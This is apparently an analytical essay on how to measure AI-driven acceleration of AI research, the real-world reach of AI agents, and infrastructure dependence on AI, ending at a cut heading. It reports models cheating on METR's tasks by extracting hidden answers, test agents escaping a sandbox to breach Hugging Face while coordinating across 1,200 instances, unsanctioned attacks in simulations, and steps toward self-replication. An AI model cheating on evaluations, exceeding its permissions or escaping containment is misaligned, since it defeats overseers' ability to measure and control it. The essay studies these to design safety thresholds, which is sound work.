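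The score is objective, and it rose quickly, but a 16-fold speed-up on this task doesn't make a laboratory 16 times faster. The task has a single goal, and the model can check its progress in minutes by running the code. The starting code also leaves a lot of room for improvement, whereas engineers have already spent years optimising the code that trains frontier models. Research more often involves choosing between ideas that would each take weeks of computing to test.

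Kirgis and colleagues tried something closer to that in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

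This is the most direct test of research ability so far, and it suggests that AI is further along in running experiments than in interpreting them. But the test covered only two papers, and the judges may have favoured their own approach. Both companies have also released stronger models since. Repeating the test every few months on several dozen papers, with judges who don't know whether a person or a model did the work, would provide a much better indicator than any measure of the share of code written by AI.

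### Time horizons

METR's time horizon summarises many tasks in one number. METR records how long skilled people take on each of more than 100 software tasks, ranging from a few minutes to about a day. It then measures how consistently a model completes each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If b is 1 and h is four hours, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The hours are a person's working time. A time horizon doesn't measure how long a model can run continuously, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

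The horizon has grown from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in the spring of 2026. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks can't give reliable values above 16 hours. A model at that level completes most of the tasks, so the task length at which it would fail half the time is among or beyond the few longest ones. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. For example, a model that completes 80% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 32 hours if b is 1, but 128 hours if b is 0.5.

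There are so few long tasks that the scoring of a handful of attempts can decide the result. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

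METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | |

None of the three ways of handling cheating is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR says the prompts and the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

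METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. That was a reasonable judgement, but a threshold based on time horizon would have had no usable measurement for one of the leading models of mid-2026.

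### From automated work to faster progress

The amount of work that AI takes over is different from the acceleration that results. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, relates the two. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, that part takes 8% of the original total time, while the remaining 20% takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 28% of the original time, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the job would be only five times faster. Anthropic met this limit as Claude wrote more code and human review became the bottleneck. The Next Web reports that the company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

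The share p refers to time spent before AI took over, which is one reason code shares mislead. If engineers used to spend a quarter of their time writing code, making that part instantaneous would speed up their work by only a third. Under the same law, the 12-fold and twofold figures might both be true. If 55% of the work that sets Anthropic's pace became 12 times faster and the rest stayed the same, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. This is only an illustration, because the survey is so weak.

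The best estimate of acceleration itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

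METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests two explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

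METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff said that AI sped up research mostly by assisting people rather than by working alone. METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of bottlenecks had changed several times, and it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

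The index may overstate how much progress has sped up. It covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI probably improves fastest, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress further, Infobae reports. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't yet evaluate the case themselves.

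The evidence from OpenAI is more mixed. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets the company's results on real research tasks as flat, which would mean newer models were no better at the work that matters most. In November, however, OpenAI published a different measure that had improved sharply.

Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text in passages it hasn't seen, so lower is better. It comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes it as a common measure of progress for all developers. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began solving long-standing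 problems in mathematics. OpenAI says the improvement accelerated steeply in 2026, but attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation. METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. The causes may differ between the two companies, but neither attribution comes from an experiment.

Models can't distort perplexity by cheating or sandbagging as easily as they can distort agent tests, because perplexity is calculated directly from their predictions. But it misses much of what makes models useful. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although later stages of training made the newer model far more capable. Scores also depend on the test passages and on how a model divides text into pieces. Microsoft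 could report a score that can be compared with OpenAI's, 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, only because the model divides text the same way and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same passages.

Even a reliable measure of acceleration wouldn't show whether the recursive reproduction number is above 1.

### Thresholds for self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* contain thresholds based on automation and on acceleration. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-day workshop that produced two more thresholds, attended by 20 experts from industry, universities, civil society and policy.

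| Set by | Level | What crosses it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | A model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Automation |
| OpenAI | Critical, leading indicator | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Automation |
| OpenAI | Critical, lagging indicator | A model generation arrives in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Acceleration |
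| Anthropic | Dramatic acceleration | Progress runs at twice its earlier pace and stays there | Acceleration |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration level 1 | Use of a model speeds up AI progress substantially from historical rates | Acceleration |
| Google DeepMind | Automation level 1 | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Automation |
| Clymer and colleagues | Threshold One | Giving up AI agents would cost a laboratory more productivity than dismissing half its engineers and researchers | Automation |
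| Clymer and colleagues | Threshold Two | AI agents can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, with little computing power or human help | Acceleration |

If a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect it with stronger security controls. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development, as it must at the same level for cyberattacks. The framework equates Critical with fully automated research, but its lagging indicator requires only a fivefold acceleration, which could happen while people still do some of the work. By Amdahl's law, making 89% of the work ten times faster would speed up the whole fivefold, and making 56% ten times faster would double its speed. METR similarly objected in its May review that Anthropic's risk report had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

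OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company has since added requirements, including formal safety cases and a review before a model advances to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had apparently not published a replacement by early December, so the April 2025 wording still defines its self-improvement levels.

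Clymer and colleagues intend their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". The thresholds are deadlines by which developers should have certain protections in place. Before Threshold One, developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems, and be able to detect AI agents that misuse computing power. Before Threshold Two, they should be ready to tell their governments quickly about new catastrophic risks and to prevent the theft of their models. Clymer and colleagues say most of these preparations take more than two years.

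Threshold One is unusually practical because a laboratory could test part of it. Managers could withdraw AI agents from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks and measure how much less those teams achieved. They would have to estimate how much output the laboratory would lose by dismissing half its staff, but the loss would probably be less than half, since the computers would keep running and the remaining staff would drop the least promising projects. On METR's central figures, Anthropic may already be near this threshold. If the pace of research doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, removing AI would reduce the pace from 2 to about 1.2 times its original level, a loss of 40%.

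Threshold Two is more demanding. AI agents would have to be able to develop capabilities that could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They would have to do this within a period such as a year, with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues accept that this may never happen. Nobody could safely run the full test, so any judgement would have to rest on indirect evidence such as trends in efficiency.

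Current measurements come closest to Anthropic's threshold. In September 2026, the company found no sustained twofold acceleration, but its published estimates rose within weeks. It estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5, thezvi reports, and 1.7 times in the one for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anyone tracking only public models would have seen the acceleration later, which is a strong reason for a threshold to cover internal models too.

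METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 indicates some acceleration but includes values both below and above 2. The answer may also depend on the cause of the acceleration, because METR's central estimate falls from 2 to about 1.8 if only the part due to AI counts. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the threshold "has already been crossed", according to thezvi. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a company report on where Anthropic stands against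 its policy. On the public evidence, Anthropic is at or close to a doubling, and its September finding is no longer a good guide.

### The case for a two-month limit

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's Critical level is triggered too late, that OpenAI certifies its own compliance, and that nobody can measure the level as written.

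The argument that the threshold would trip too late starts from the fivefold acceleration. If "several months" means six, AI would make 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the threshold trips. The post's estimate of roughly three years also includes progress during the build-up to the fivefold pace. The framework doesn't define "several", and if it means three, the total is only 15 months plus the build-up. Either way, development would continue through the period when oversight was falling behind fastest. The leading indicator doesn't help much, because a superhuman research scientist would already be the dangerous system.

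The framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protections, a provision the post calls an escape hatch. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, and it says any adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and must leave its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

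According to the post, outside testers examined GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but nobody outside OpenAI examined it for self-improvement. This partly changed in June, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that it did not meet the Critical level. However, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and warned the public not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

The objection about measurement is partly right, because OpenAI doesn't say what counts as a generation of improvement or how to establish that two improvements are equivalent. The company could therefore dispute almost any measurement. The post also suggests that measurement error might hide a fivefold acceleration, but METR's work at Anthropic makes that less likely. If the error grew in proportion, a true fivefold acceleration would give an interval of roughly 4 to 7 times the normal rate of progress,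 which is still well above normal. Anthropic's twofold threshold would come much earlier, but detecting it requires more precise measurement.

The post proposes a simpler rule of halting development when an independent body judges that a model's 50% time horizon has passed two months. The threshold is two months because a good researcher might take about that long to write a paper that NeurIPS would accept. The post describes this number as somewhat arbitrary and says it may be too permissive. Its argument is mainly for making a concrete commitment in advance.

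The two-month limit equals about 340 hours of full-time work, more than 20 times the longest horizon that METR can measure reliably. The rule would have to specify how to score cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was about a thirtieth of the limit when cheating attempts counted as failures, but above 270 hours, and possibly over the limit, when they counted as successes. OpenAI's framework lets the company use a conservative upper bound on a model's ability when sandbagging prevents an honest result. The same approach to cheating would probably have stopped Sol, a model that METR considered unexceptional.

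A better set of tasks would solve part of the problem. Thirty two-month tasks, with two people attempting each one, would take ten years of skilled labour. That is a small expense for companies of this size, but the work would have to start soon. The post assumes that horizons double every three and a half months, and the hoped-for preparation time is about two years. At that rate, horizons would grow from 16 hours in the spring of 2026 to 340 hours about 15 months later, around the middle of 2027. Any safety margin would bring the date forward.

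The tasks would also have to resemble research. METR's tasks are software problems with clear rules for success, so a model could pass a two-month programming test and still be unable to write the paper that inspired the limit. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering on two projects but produced results that the original researchers wouldn't accept. A two-month limit would be more useful if independent researchers judged the models on complete, unpublished research projects, although each judgement would take longer and leave more room for dispute.

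## Measuring what a system can do to the outside world

A system's ability to affect the outside world, or external actuation, depends on its access as well as its capability. A model with a company credit card can lose real money in an afternoon, even if it is much weaker than a model that greatly speeds up AI research but cannot affect anything outside its laboratory. There is not yet a single measure of external actuation, but an operator can record which channels a system has, the permissions on each, how fast and how often it acts, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how skilfully it uses its access.

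### The parts of actuation

Channels are the routes by which a system affects things outside itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, covers the main ones in *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). An agent may be able to run code, control a browser or a whole desktop, log in to accounts, spend from a digital wallet, post on social media, call people, instruct other agents, or move machinery such as a robotic arm.

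Some channels allow a much wider range of actions than others. A tool that transfers one cryptocurrency allows only that action, but a browser lets an agent do most of what a person can do on the web. Messaging people also allows a wide range of actions, because the agent may persuade them to do what it can't do itself.

Permissions restrict what a system can do through a channel. They include spending limits, lists of approved recipients and rules requiring a person to confirm each action. Because these are settings, an operator can list them exactly.

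Speed and reversibility determine how much goes wrong before anyone steps in. If an agent takes r actions a minute and runs for t minutes before a person intervenes, and if a fraction q of its actions are irreversible, the expected number of irreversible actions is

r × t × q

An agent that acts every five seconds for 45 minutes takes 540 actions. If 0.8% of them are irreversible, about four can't be undone. This count doesn't measure how much harm each action does, and deleting one database can do more harm than sending a hundred ill-judged emails. The operator should therefore also record the largest loss that a single action could cause.

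Skill is the hardest part to measure. A system can do little with only skill or only access, so an average of the parts would be misleading. Keeping a separate record for each channel makes more sense.

### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues offer a framework for everything on this list except skill. They leave skill out because researchers haven't agreed on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, what smaller abilities make up those capabilities, or at what level they become dangerous. An operator can decide what to connect an agent to without answering these questions.

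The framework's three elements are deployment context, affordances and permissions. Deployment context is what a system is used for and the setting in which it is used. An army might use one system to transcribe old documents and another to help select targets. Both have the same setting, but only the second is in a high-stakes context. Affordances are the resources and opportunities that let a system affect the world, such as internet access. Permissions authorise the system to use them. To post on a social media site, for example, an agent needs both access to the site and permission to post there.

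Suppose a small furniture company uses an agent to help buy office supplies, and then gives it an email account and a payment card.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Drafts orders, which an employee checks and sends | Orders and pays for supplies by itself |
| Affordances | Stock list and supplier catalogues | Also an email account and a payment card |
| Permissions | Read both and write drafts | Also read and send any email, and spend up to £200 per payment |
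| People it can contact | One employee | Anyone with an email address |
| Worst likely error | A bad draft, which the employee discards | Money paid to a fraudster, or confidential information sent to a stranger |

The model is the same in both columns, so a test of its capabilities would give the same result. The £200 limit applies to each payment, so an agent making one payment a minute could spend £12,000 in an hour without breaking it. A daily cap of £500 would limit the loss directly.

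The two new channels are riskier together than apart. Email lets strangers send the agent false invoices, and the card lets the agent pay them. Reviewing each channel separately could miss this risk, which is a reason to repeat the whole review whenever an agent gains a channel.

Stix and colleagues would ask whether the agent needs each affordance and permission, what else each one makes possible, and how to restrict the ones that remain. In their example of an agent that manages someone's inbox, they would remove its internet access, which it doesn't need to answer emails, and its permission to delete messages, since it can archive them instead. They would also limit its file access to a folder that only the user can fill, or require the user's approval before it sends anything. The furniture company could similarly let its agent write to and pay only approved suppliers. The agent would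 keep both new channels, but its permitted reach would shrink to a short list of companies and £500 a day.

Stix and colleagues suggest looking for settings where a malfunction would probably cause severe harm, and where complexity and lack of time would let it spread, such as critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. They would refuse deployment for a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards. The framework doesn't produce a score, and two reviewers could fill in the same checklist and still disagree about whether a context is high-stakes.

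They also expect the framework to become less effective. Restrictions make an agent less useful, so companies will be tempted to loosen them as models improve. Future systems may persuade people to grant more access, or find ways around the limits without asking.

### Channels and autonomy in practice

Stein's data cover 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted them into tools that read information, tools that analyze it and action tools, which change something. Human reviewers agreed with 81% of these labels. Over the 16 months, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%, mainly because developers adopted general tools for controlling browsers and computers.

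Payments are the clearest high-stakes case. The number of tool packages that could make them rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of tools rose about 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools seem to have grown at roughly the same rate as tools overall. The increase still matters to financial regulators, who have to deal with the number of agents that can move money, whatever their share of the total. In other high-stakes occupations, Stein found that published tools mostly supported less serious tasks. Medical tools, for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions.

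Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the packages, and counted each installation as one use of every tool in the package. An agent that installs a browser tool and only reads web pages therefore adds to the action total. The data also exclude private tools, so they understate what agents can do. Download data may become less informative, because an agent that writes its own tools as it needs them may never publish them. The share of new packages with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% to 62% in 13 months.

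Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides data on how long agents work without human intervention. In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, a turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median barely changed, so an indicator based on typical use would not have shown this increase.

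Turn length is awkward to use in a threshold because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users used the agent differently. A count of actions between human checks would not depend on the model's speed, but it could still shift as the mix of users changes.

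Anthropic also examined almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they were still watching its work.

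These figures are reassuring about ordinary use in early 2026. But Claude itself made the classifications, and Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation. The data come from one company and end in February, before the release of several stronger models. An average over a million calls also provides little information about the few agents with the widest access, which matter most for a cutoff.

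### Skill in using the access

AISI measures how well models can attack computer networks with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

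AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by this much roughly a quarter of the time. A second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial system, provides better evidence of improvement. The earlier version never finished it, and the later one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions had the same name, so a change like this could go untested if a threshold requires new tests only when a developer releases a new model.

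Attacks on the ranges are easier than real ones because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and triggering alarms doesn't lower the score. Scores can therefore overstate how well a model would do in a real attack. But the tests also understate ability, because AISI limits how much text a model can process in each attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

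AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it completed, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

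Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. Neither model had human help. These runs are many times longer than the longest Claude Code turns of the previous winter, so data on ordinary use are a poor guide to how long a model can keep working towards a goal. A price this low would hardly limit how often someone could repeat the attempt.

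Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team to respond, and AISI had turned off some standard defences for technical reasons. A network fault also gave the models more access than AISI intended. AISI ran the tests with the models' safeguards against cyberattacks disabled, so the results don't apply to the public versions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because it hadn't seen models do this kind of original security research before.

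*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, reached a more cautious conclusion about one of the same models. It judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular and AISI may define "hardened" differently, and the fault in AISI's network may have helped the model. Irregular also found almost no improvement in evasion, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. The lack of a security team in Zero Energy therefore matters more, because defenders would have tested evasion, the skill that had improved least.

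AISI has also tested abilities, such as obtaining computing power, that a model would need to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. In controlled settings, success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI reports that general autonomy improved too, with success on hour-long software tasks rising from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%.

Passing tests of the separate steps in self-replication is much easier than completing the whole process. If the process had five steps and a model succeeded at each 60% of the time, independently, it would complete all five in only about 8% of attempts. It would also have to get past identity checks and avoid notice by the companies whose computers it used. But at that 8% rate, a model that could try ten times without anyone stopping it would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluations should therefore report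 how many attempts a system can make along with its success rate. Stix and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether self-replication is necessary for a loss of control, so a low self-replication score isn't enough to rule that out.

### Permitted and actual reach

A system's permitted reach is what its operator has allowed it to affect, while its actual reach is what it can affect in practice. The two differed widely in several incidents in 2026.

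In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents that were supposed to stay inside a closed environment. The agents got out and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and was not on any list of systems they could use. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats the incident as proof that a model can carry out a complete attack in the real world. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and so has an interest in dramatic conclusions, but this one seems fair.

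The agents could also do more than their permissions allowed because they communicated with each other. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. An inventory that described each agent separately would have listed 1,200 agents with narrow permissions and missed what they could do together. METR thought the agents entered another company's network mainly for an ordinary reason, to understand how the test scored them.

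The tests that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July had a simpler fault. The company had misconfigured them, and its models breached three real organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model's harmful software ran on 15 systems. In such cases the channel exists from the start, but the operator has not listed it. Meta and Google also disclosed misconfigured tests, and another incident that year involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

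Simulations give some idea of how often a model will exceed its permissions when it can. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's filters switched off, GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. Even at the lower rate, there would be nearly a 50% chance of at least one such attack in ten runs. Both rates apply only to the simulations, in which the targets were fictional.

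A list of granted permissions is therefore a lower bound on reach. It is still worth keeping because it is exact and an operator can easily draw it up before an agent runs. If the listed permissions already exceed a threshold, the operator can restrict the agent without testing it. If they fall below the threshold, how well the list describes the agent's reach depends largely on the model's skill. The list is a fair description of where a model can go if the model can't break into even a weakly defended network. But if the model has solved Zero Energy, a cautious operator would count every machine connected to its own as within reach, however well protected.

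This would put many harmless systems over the threshold. It might also be too strict for public versions of a model, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests. Such a rule would have to specify whether it applies with the safeguards on or off. Applying it with them off is stricter, and makes sense wherever someone could remove them, for example by stealing the model's weights.

A test in a closed environment may not show the most a system can do, because the simulated network contains a limited number of machines. Once a model takes over all of them on every attempt, the test can't show how much further it could go. AISI expected Zero Energy to survive the year, which shows how easily experts can misjudge where that limit lies. Operators can supplement such tests by counting how often a system tries to exceed its permissions in ordinary use, including failed attempts. The count has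 to come from equipment that the system can't alter.

Tests with real connections would reveal more, but they can cause the harm they are meant to measure. AISI gave agents open internet access in some tests because a human attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people, beyond the scope of their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests, and has since tightened controls on internet access and begun to monitor tests as they run. These controls make the tests safer but less like a real attack, so any threshold based on the tests has to include a margin for capabilities they could not safely measure.

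## Measuring dependence of critical infrastructure on AI

Imagine two regions with 100 water companies each. In the north, 90 companies use AI to forecast demand, and engineers read the forecast before they set the pumps. In the south, only 20 companies use AI, but they supply the largest cities, and the AI sets the pumps itself. A survey would show more AI use in the north, but if the AI stopped working tonight, the north would have slightly worse forecasts, while the southern cities might run out of water.

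The word "integration" covers at least five quantities, and each can change without the others.

| Quantity | What it describes | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | How widely operators use AI | Share of operators using it, by number and by customers served |
| Authority | Whether AI advises, acts after approval or controls equipment directly | Share of control actions that take effect without a person's approval |
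| Dependence | What an operator loses without the AI | Service lost, and hours until manual operation restores it |
| Concentration | How many operators rely on one model or cloud | Concentration index for each layer of the supply chain |
| Coupling | How far a failure spreads | Total service lost, divided by the service lost where the failure began |

The presence of AI is the easiest part of dependence to measure, but an operator can miss AI that is built into other equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, warns that some industrial devices now include AI and may need an internet connection to work. It advises operators to list every AI component and everything else that relies on one.

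Authority is harder to judge, because approval can become a formality. If staff accept 99.9% of an AI's recommendations within a few seconds, the AI has nearly direct control, even if the procedure requires human approval. An operator can check this in a simulator by inserting clearly wrong recommendations and counting how many the staff reject.

To measure dependence, an operator withdraws the AI and records how far service falls and for how long. Multiplying the two gives the loss in hours of full service, but disruptions of different severity can have the same total. A water company that drops to 60% of normal supply for five hours loses two hours of full service. One that drops to 95% for 40 hours loses the same amount, but its customers may not notice. The operator should therefore report the size and duration of the drop separately.

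Unplanned outages can provide similar evidence without a drill. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) cites a working paper that found associations between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume, price volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices. Measurements from short outages probably understate dependence, because people can postpone some of their work until the service returns.

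Coupling is the spread of a failure beyond the operator where it began. If losing an AI system directly cuts off 100 megawatts of electricity, and the disturbance then trips equipment elsewhere that supplied another 300, the coupling factor is 4. Real data on coupling mostly cover technology failures in general. According to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*, financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025. About 29% began with a failure at an outside provider, and about a third affected more than one country. Two thirds caused little or no disruption.

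These are counts of reports, so one shared failure can appear many times. A February outage of TARGET, the settlement system run by the euro area's central banks, led to many reports, as did the blackout in Spain and Portugal that April. Supervisors could roughly measure coupling by dividing the number of reports by the number of separate underlying failures.

### One model behind several suppliers

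The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. Suppose three companies sell control software to a country's electricity networks, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The index is

0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

The index is 1 if a single supplier serves the whole market and approaches 0 if many small ones share it. It is also the chance that two customers picked at random, in proportion to market share, use the same supplier. American competition authorities treat a market above 0.18 as highly concentrated, so 0.38 is high. Still, that value suggests that no single failure could affect more than half the market.

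That protection may not exist, because each supplier might have built its product on a general-purpose model from the same developer. Withdrawing the model would then affect all three.

| Arrangement | Shares by underlying model | Index | Largest share lost at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate models | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.38 | 50% |
| The 50% and 20% suppliers share a model | 70%, 30% | 0.58 | 70% |
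| All three share a model | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |

The gap can be much wider. If ten suppliers with equal shares all use the same model, the index is 0.10 for suppliers, which looks like healthy competition, and 1 for models.

The Financial Stability Board divides the supply chain for generative AI into chips, computing infrastructure (mainly cloud services), training data, models and applications. An analyst could calculate an index for each layer, but failures in different layers affect users at different speeds. Chips already in use keep working if their manufacturer stops production, whereas an outage of a cloud service or a model hosted by its developer affects customers within minutes.

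An error in a shared model can affect one supplier's product and not another's, because suppliers may use different versions and add their own checks. But these checks don't help when a developer or regulator withdraws the model itself, as would happen in a cutoff. Anyone planning a cutoff therefore needs the index for models, even if the index for suppliers is adequate for ordinary faults.

Models with published weights complicate this further. An operator can keep a copy on its own computers, so it no longer depends on the developer to keep the service running, and the developer can't switch that copy off.

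### How the EU designates critical technology providers

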